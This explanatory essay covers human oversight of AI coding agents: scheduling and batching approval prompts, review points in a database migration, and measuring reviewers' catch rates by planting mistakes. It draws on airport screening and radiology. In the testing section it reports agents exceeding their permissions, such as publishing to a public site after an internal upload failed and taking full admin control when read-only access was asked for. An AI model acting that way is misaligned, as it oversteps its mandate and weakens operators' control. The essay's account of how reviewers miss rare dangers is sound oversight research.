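Negotiation lets the reviewer leave a request unanswered, a weakness that matters more for agents than for the game. A badge that turns into an immediate prompt as the deadline approaches would fix this. Reviewers should also be able to change the setting, because preferences differ. Of the 36 participants, 17 liked negotiation best, but nine ranked it third or last.

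### When coding assistants speak up

Mediated delivery needs software that can recognise a good moment. In *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, Iqbal and Bailey (2007) found that statistical models detected breaks in unfamiliar tasks reasonably well but were worse than expected at distinguishing major breaks from minor ones. Holding notifications until a break reduced frustration.

Newer coding tools use simple signals to time their help. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) describes an assistant that offers help when the programmer has completed a block of code, run the program or edited several lines at once. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a tool that withholds suggestions while the programmer is typing fast or making many corrections.

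*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) tested the timing of suggestions during ordinary work. Fifteen professional developers used an assistant that made a total of 229 suggestions about code quality over five days. They engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came at a boundary in their work, such as just after committing a change to the project, and dismissed 62% of those that came in the middle of a task, such as after declining an edit. Timing may not explain the whole difference, because someone who has just turned down one suggestion may be less receptive to the next.

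Developers can ignore the help these tools offer with little consequence, but they have to answer an approval prompt. A developer who engages with that prompt after a commit may still approve the wrong thing. None of these studies measured whether better timing helps people catch an agent's mistakes.

### What has to come at once

Most approval prompts can wait for a break in the reviewer's work because the action itself does no harm while the harness holds it. An alarm about something already happening can't wait, since any harm may continue until someone responds.

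| Request | When to deliver it | Example from the web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is under way, or the system has stopped in an unsafe state | At once | Emails are going out with a wrong link |
| The harness is holding an action, and waiting costs something | At the next break, or sooner if the deadline comes first | The email with password links at step 34 |
| The answer will shape later steps | At the next break | Can two customers share an email address? |
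| The work is done, and the shop can undo it | In a batch, before the backup expires | Records deleted at step 22 |
| Nothing needs a decision | Never; the log is enough | A test has passed |

The third row is more urgent than it looks if the agent carries on with a guess, because late answers are worth much less. The agent should either stop or work on something that doesn't depend on the answer.

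Adamczyk and Bailey suggest that a notification could have its own time limit, and that software could look for the best moment within it. For an agent's request, the harness and the reviewer's rules should set the limit, not the agent.

The AI can make some urgent requests earlier. After the web shop switches databases, customers can't log in until they get the email from step 34, so waiting for approval keeps them locked out longer. The reviewer could approve the text and the recipient list before the switch begins, when nobody is waiting. The harness would then send the email if neither had changed, and ask again otherwise.

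### One reviewer and four agents

The timing of requests matters more when one person supervises several agents. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a customer story published by Anthropic, quotes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when needed. That depends on the agents asking at the right time, because one person can't watch four logs while doing other work. Even with a single agent, six of the eight people Zhou and colleagues first observed said that being able to take control left them unsure when to check.

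Suppose a person supervises four agents alongside their own work, and each agent needs an answer about every 10 minutes. A request then arrives every two and a half minutes on average, or 24 times an hour. Each takes 30 seconds to answer, plus an assumed minute for the reviewer to get back into their own work.

If requests came at even intervals, answering each one immediately would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 minutes of every hour. Real requests bunch together, so the reviewer sometimes answers two in a row or gets the next one before they have settled back into their work. With random arrivals, the reviewer loses about 28 minutes of every hour, and the remaining 32 are broken into stretches of about two and a half minutes.

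The harness could instead collect the requests and deliver them every b minutes, so that the reviewer has to get back into their own work only once per batch:

Reviewer's minutes per hour = 24 × 0.5 + 60/b

The agents pay for this if they stop while they wait. If an agent works for w minutes on average before its next request, and that time varies at random, then:

Share of time an agent stands idle = 1 − (w/b)(1 − e^(−b/w))

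| Requests answered | Reviewer's time per hour | Unbroken stretch of own work | Average wait | Idle time if agents stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 28 min | 2.5 min | Almost none | Almost none |
| Every 10 min | 18 min | 7 min | 5 min | 37% |
| Every 15 min | 16 min | 11 min | 7.5 min | 48% |
| Every 30 min | 14 min | 23 min | 15 min | 68% |

The three middle columns assume that the agents find other work while they wait. If they stopped instead, they would ask less often, and with 10-minute batches the reviewer would spend about 14 minutes an hour on their questions instead of 18. The idle times don't include the time the reviewer takes to answer.

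Batching questions every 10 minutes gives most of the possible saving in reviewer time, because the reviewer spends 12 minutes answering in total however the questions arrive. Longer batches mainly give the reviewer longer stretches of undisturbed work. If the agents stop while they wait for answers, 10-minute batches mean that four agents produce only as much as two and a half would. Running six agents would restore nearly all the lost output and still take only about 17 minutes of the reviewer's hour, but the reviewer would have to keep track of six runs.

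The case for batching depends heavily on the assumption that recovery takes a minute. If it took seven seconds, as at the worst moments in Iqbal and Bailey's experiment, answering everything immediately would take about 14 minutes an hour, and answering in 10-minute batches would take about 13. That saving is too small to justify leaving the agents idle more than a third of the time. Recovering a train of thought in a difficult program surely takes longer than resuming a small laboratory task, but a team should time it before building its schedule around batches.

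Batching also doesn't spare the reviewer from having to recall what each agent was doing. *ParallelPilot* (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once and found that they already struggle to monitor and coordinate them. Sixteen developers tested its tool for this and reported that they recovered context more easily and felt comfortable supervising more sessions, though feeling comfortable doesn't show that they caught more mistakes.

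Each request in a batch should therefore come with a line stating the agent's task and what the agent has done since the reviewer's last answer. The harness should also hold other routine requests until the reviewer finishes the current one, or the reviewer may lose their place, as the Detroit crew did. Large batches of similar requests can lead to the same careless approval as frequent prompts.

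Reducing the number of requests helps more than rearranging them. Before auto mode existed, the Nuro engineer built a prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. If such a filter removed 90% of the requests here, one would arrive about every 25 minutes. Answering each immediately would take under four minutes an hour, so there would be little reason to batch them. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under its previous default. How safe that is depends on which actions the filter approves.

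### When the convenient moment is too late

Waiting for a moment that suits the reviewer can delay an urgent action. The price of a trade can worsen while the reviewer finishes a paragraph, and a customer may need an answer today. Delay is worse under management by exception, where an action runs unless someone objects, because the action can run before the harness notifies the reviewer. Software that waits for breaks in the reviewer's work should therefore never delay notice of these actions.

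While the harness holds an action for approval, the agent can work on something else if the job has independent parts. For example, an agent waiting for permission to publish one report can start on the next. But most steps in the web shop's run depend on the one before. If the agent continues past step 22 without an answer, it will be testing and switching to a database whose contents the reviewer may still reject.

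Agents also do worse when they switch between tasks. *Switch-SWE* (2026) tested seven coding agents on software tasks, either without a break or with other unfinished tasks in between. Switching lowered the share of tasks they solved by 11.5 percentage points on average and raised the cost for all seven. The likely reasons resemble the human ones, since the agent has to find the part of its history that belongs to the current task and work out how far it had got. In one coding agent, a module that selected the relevant history and summarised the state of the task improved completion by 5.5 to 15.5 points when the tasks involved the same codebase.

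The switching in that test happened within one continuous session. Giving the other work to a separate agent should avoid the confusion, but it adds another run to supervise. For a short wait, leaving the agent idle may be better, because it loses little time and can't do work that assumes an answer it hasn't received.

If the agent keeps working while a request is held, its work may change what the request would do. Suppose the reviewer gets a request to delete 412 duplicates and approves it 10 minutes later, after the agent has merged two more tables. The same command might now delete 600 records. The harness should check the target again just before the action runs, and send the request back to the reviewer if the target no longer matches what they approved.

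## Putting the review points together and testing them

The web shop can now combine its checks into one schedule. Before step 1, the reviewer edits the plan and answers the agent's questions, including whether two customers can share an email address. The reviewer also sets a rule that the agent may read the old database but not change it. An automatic check screens every action during the run, and any alarm pauses the agent at once.

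| Steps | How the agent proceeds | What triggers a stop | How the shop undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–21: copy and test | Freely | An attempt to change the old database | Delete the copy and start again |
| 22: delete duplicates | Freely, in one transaction, with a review afterwards | More deletions than the agent listed | Reinsert records from the table of deleted ones |
| 23–33: test and switch | Freely, with a review afterwards | A failed test, or orders arriving in both databases | Run a prepared script that switches back, then carry over new orders |
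| 34: email customers | After approval, in small batches | A wrong link in the first batch | It can't, but it can send a correction |
| 35–38: tidy up | Freely, with a review afterwards | A deletion outside the temporary files | Restore a snapshot of the files |
| 39: delete the old database | After approval | A target other than the old database | It can't |
| 40: write the report | Freely, with a final review | None | Correct the report |

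The agent takes 38 of the 40 steps without a prompt and waits for approval at the other two, so the schedule removes 95% of the prompts that approving every step would require. The reviews after steps 33 and 38 come immediately before the two prompts, so the run pauses four times. The automatic check may add a few prompts if it blocks several actions in a row. If the shop keeps the old database for another month, step 39 is no longer part of the run and one prompt remains.

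The reviewer may not save any time. Volunteers took about 33 seconds to answer a prompt that stated an action's combined effect, so 40 such prompts would take 22 minutes. If the reviewer spends one of those minutes on the two remaining prompts, that leaves about four minutes for the plan and for each of the four reviews. That is long enough to look through the deleted records whose first names don't match.

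The reviewer can read the email's text at the review after step 22, which shortens the pause before step 34.

### Planting mistakes

The schedule depends on the reviewer noticing a wrong deletion and on the restore working. Neither a high approval rate nor a reviewer's feeling of control is evidence that these will happen. Yan's participants felt about equally in control whether they approved every action or wrote their own rules, although the rule-writers blocked much less overreach.

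A team can measure the catch rate by planting harmless mistakes, as Anthropic did with its testers, and counting how many the reviewers catch. When a planted command replaces a real one on the screen, the harness should discard the reviewer's answer, tell the reviewer it was a test, and then show the real request. Otherwise, a reviewer who correctly refuses the planted command also blocks the harmless command it replaced.

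Review points need to be tested with planted mistakes too. The web shop could add two invented customers who share an email address to the list of deleted records that the reviewer sees, without changing either database.

Good test cases resemble mistakes that agents actually make. Anthropic describes three such mistakes that its automatic check stopped inside the company. One agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. Another tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster. A third was asked to set up read-only access to billing and chose a role with full administrative control. A team could turn its own near misses into test prompts.

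Planted cases also give a rough count of the real mistakes that got through:

Real mistakes ≈ real mistakes caught / catch rate on planted ones

If reviewers catch 30% of the planted mistakes and six real ones, there were probably about 20 real mistakes, and the reviewers missed 14 of them. This estimate assumes that planted and real mistakes are equally easy to catch. If the planted ones are easier, the reviewers missed more than 14 real ones.

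### Fake guns in real luggage

Airports have tested their baggage screeners this way for years. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) that at many airports, screeners who catch too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

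At the European airport in that study, screeners caught 88% of the fakes. But 51 of them rated a sample of 600 images and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene. An object might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. They found such problems in 65% of images of loose items in a tray and 8% of images of bags. Screeners who learn to recognise these fakes can score well without getting better at finding real weapons. Reviewers could likewise learn to recognise planted commands if the commands named servers the company doesn't own.

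The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has also had trouble with its test results. According to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), nearly 14% of airports submitted no results from their fake images in 2013. The TSA uses the results it does get to maintain the images. It may replace an image that nearly every screener spots, and it checks whether an image that screeners often miss is unrealistically hard.

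The TSA also sends people through checkpoints with hidden weapons. Local staff ran most of these tests. In 2015 a contractor also ran them at 40 airports, and screeners did worse on the contractor's tests. TSA officials suspected that the local tests hadn't stayed secret. Smaller airports struggled to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. Someone outside the reviewer's team should therefore choose and time the test cases for an agent.

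### Rare mistakes are easier to miss

Fake threats also make threats less rare, which helps counter the prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search pictures somewhat like baggage scans. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People seem to give up the search sooner after seeing many pictures without a target.

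Some of these misses happen because people press the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, had 20 people look for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures with a tool | Missed, no correction possible | Missed, correction possible |
|---|---|---|
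| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People had often seen the tool but answered too quickly. A harness could therefore wait a few seconds before acting on each approval, so that the reviewer can withdraw it. The delay would help only reviewers who realise their mistake, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites work in which the option to correct an answer made no difference in harder searches.

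Low prevalence affects experts doing their normal work too. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested radiologists who screen for breast cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *Cancer's rarity may lead to mammography misses*, the researchers slipped 100 cases, half of them with cancer, into nine months of ordinary screening, in which about 1% of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in one three-hour session, they missed 12%. An earlier radiology experiment, cited by Fleck and Mitroff, had found no significant effect of prevalence, so the size of the effect probably depends on the task.

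People may miss very rare targets much more often. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players searched luggage for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A good agent's dangerous actions could easily be that rare.

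The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. An "Approve" button that stays grey for five seconds is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes the misses mainly to drifting attention, and a reviewer's mind can wander during a forced wait too.

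### Why one group caught 60% and another 13.6%

The prevalence effect may help explain a large gap between two studies of approval prompts. Yan's participants blocked 59.6% of overreach when every action required their approval, while Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. In Yan's study, 7 of the 18 actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers each saw one planted command, in some cases after 50 or more routine prompts.

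A rough calculation shows how much of the gap could be due to rarity. The odds of a miss are the number of misses for each catch. As targets became rare in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, the odds rose 5.7 times, from 7/93 to 30/70. Yan's participants had odds of 40.4/59.6, or 0.68. Multiplying by 5.7 gives 3.86, which corresponds to a catch rate of 1/(1 + 3.86), or about 21%. The same calculation with the mammogram figures gives about 32%. Rarity alone could therefore account for much of the gap if it affects people who judge an agent's actions as strongly as it affects people who search pictures, which nobody has tested.

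The studies also differ in other ways:

| | Yan | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 34 people who didn't work in software | 1,053 professional testers |
| Their task | Supervising an assistant through a simulated day | Taking part in a coding study |
| What they should block | Actions beyond the user's request | A clearly dangerous command |
| How the prompt described it | In plain language, with amounts and recipients | As a command |
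| What they knew beforehand | They had just answered questions about spending, sending, deleting and private data | They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what |

Most of these differences would help Yan's participants. The opening questions drew their attention to the kinds of action that mattered, and the prompts required no technical knowledge. They weren't especially slow readers, since they made 18 decisions in 142 seconds, or about eight seconds each.

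"Blocking" doesn't mean quite the same thing in the two studies either. Someone who refuses a $25 lounge pass may be watchful, or may just not want to spend $25. Yan's participants blocked 79% of the public posts about the user's travels but only 12% of the calls to the airport. Excluding the airport calls, they blocked 68% of overreach.

One of Anthropic's results also suggests that rarity isn't the whole explanation. Testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, before they had seen a long run of harmless prompts. Earlier work with coding agents may have already led them to expect harmless prompts. The later fall to about 5% is equally consistent with the prevalence effect and with boredom.

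A better experiment would show everyone the same prompts and randomly vary how many are wrong, for example one in three for some people and one in 50 for others. Until someone runs it, rarity is a likely but unproven cause of the gap.

### How often to plant a test

If people miss mistakes because mistakes are rare, planting more of them should help. Becker and colleagues tested this with students who searched for a letter T among Ls, or for either a T or an O. They added 50 planted targets, and after each one the screen showed where it was. This made people better at finding the real targets. But in the experiments with two targets, when every planted target was the same letter, people got no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking showed that this was because they looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often.

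A reviewer who sees many planted deletions may likewise get better at catching deletions but not data leaks. The test cases should cover every kind of mistake that matters, though the benefit may be less narrow than experiments with simple letters suggest.

Chen and Howe got less encouraging results when they compared two ways of reading simulated scans that took about the same effort. Either two people read every scan, or one person did, with enough planted targets to raise the share of scans with a target from 4% to 44%. The planted targets made people report more real targets but also more false ones, and did not convincingly improve their ability to tell the two apart. Reviewers who expect tests may similarly refuse more actions, whether correct or not, so a team should also count how many correct actions its reviewers refuse.

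Frequent tests also spoil the measurement. If one prompt in 10 is a planted mistake, reviewers will probably be more alert than they would be with one real mistake in 200, and the measured catch rate will be too high. But rare tests take a long time to give a usable figure. The margin of error for a catch rate d measured on n planted cases is roughly:

Margin = 1.96 × √(d(1 − d)/n)

A team that catches 5 of 10 planted mistakes knows only that its catch rate is probably between about 19% and 81%. If it catches 25 of 50, the range is 36% to 64%. At one planted mistake per 200 prompts and 100 prompts a day, collecting 50 takes 100 working days. Pooling results across several reviewers is faster, but the average can hide a reviewer who approves everything.

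The web shop's schedule has only two prompts, so the shop can't hide a test among hundreds of others. It could instead rehearse the run on a copy of its data, with a few colleagues who don't know about the married couple. If three of four colleagues miss the wrongly deleted record, the shop should redesign the review before the real run. If all four find it, the result is encouraging but weak evidence, since four reviewers who each had a 50% chance of finding the record would all find it one time in 16.

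### Five measures to keep

| Measure | What it can reveal | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on planted mistakes, with the share of correct actions refused | Whether reviewers can tell wrong actions from right ones | Show better evidence, or take the action away from the agent |
| Time per decision | Approvals too quick for anyone to have read the request, or requests that are hard to understand | Remove routine prompts, or rewrite the unclear ones |
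| Prompts per hour | How much of the reviewer's attention goes on routine requests | Let the automatic check handle more, or batch what can wait |
| Stops that came too late | Whether harm became permanent before the run halted | Pause on the alarm, move the review earlier, or hold the action |
| Restores that worked | Whether actions that the shop treats as reversible really are | Repair the backup, and require approval until it works |

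A single figure is easy to misread. Fewer prompts per hour could be progress, or it could mean that the automatic check has started to allow actions that a person should see. A team that loosens the check should therefore plant test cases that the check ought to stop, as well as those meant for people. If decisions take longer, people may be reading more carefully or the prompt may be more confusing, and the catch rate helps to tell which.

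Late stops are harder to count than late answers, because someone has to work out when the harm became permanent. For each stop, the team can record when the first wrong action ran, when the alarm went off, when the agent halted and when its last effect ended. If most of the delay comes before the alarm, a faster stop button won't help much. Real emergencies may be too rare to learn from, so the team should also run drills that set off an alarm during a harmless run while the reviewer is away from the desk.

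The restore is the easiest part to test, and the web shop can do it before step 1. Someone adds an invented customer to a test copy of the new database, deletes the record the way step 22 would, places a few test orders and then tries to restore the customer. If the record returns and the orders are still there, the agent can delete duplicates without approval. If not, step 22 needs approval, like steps 34 and 39.
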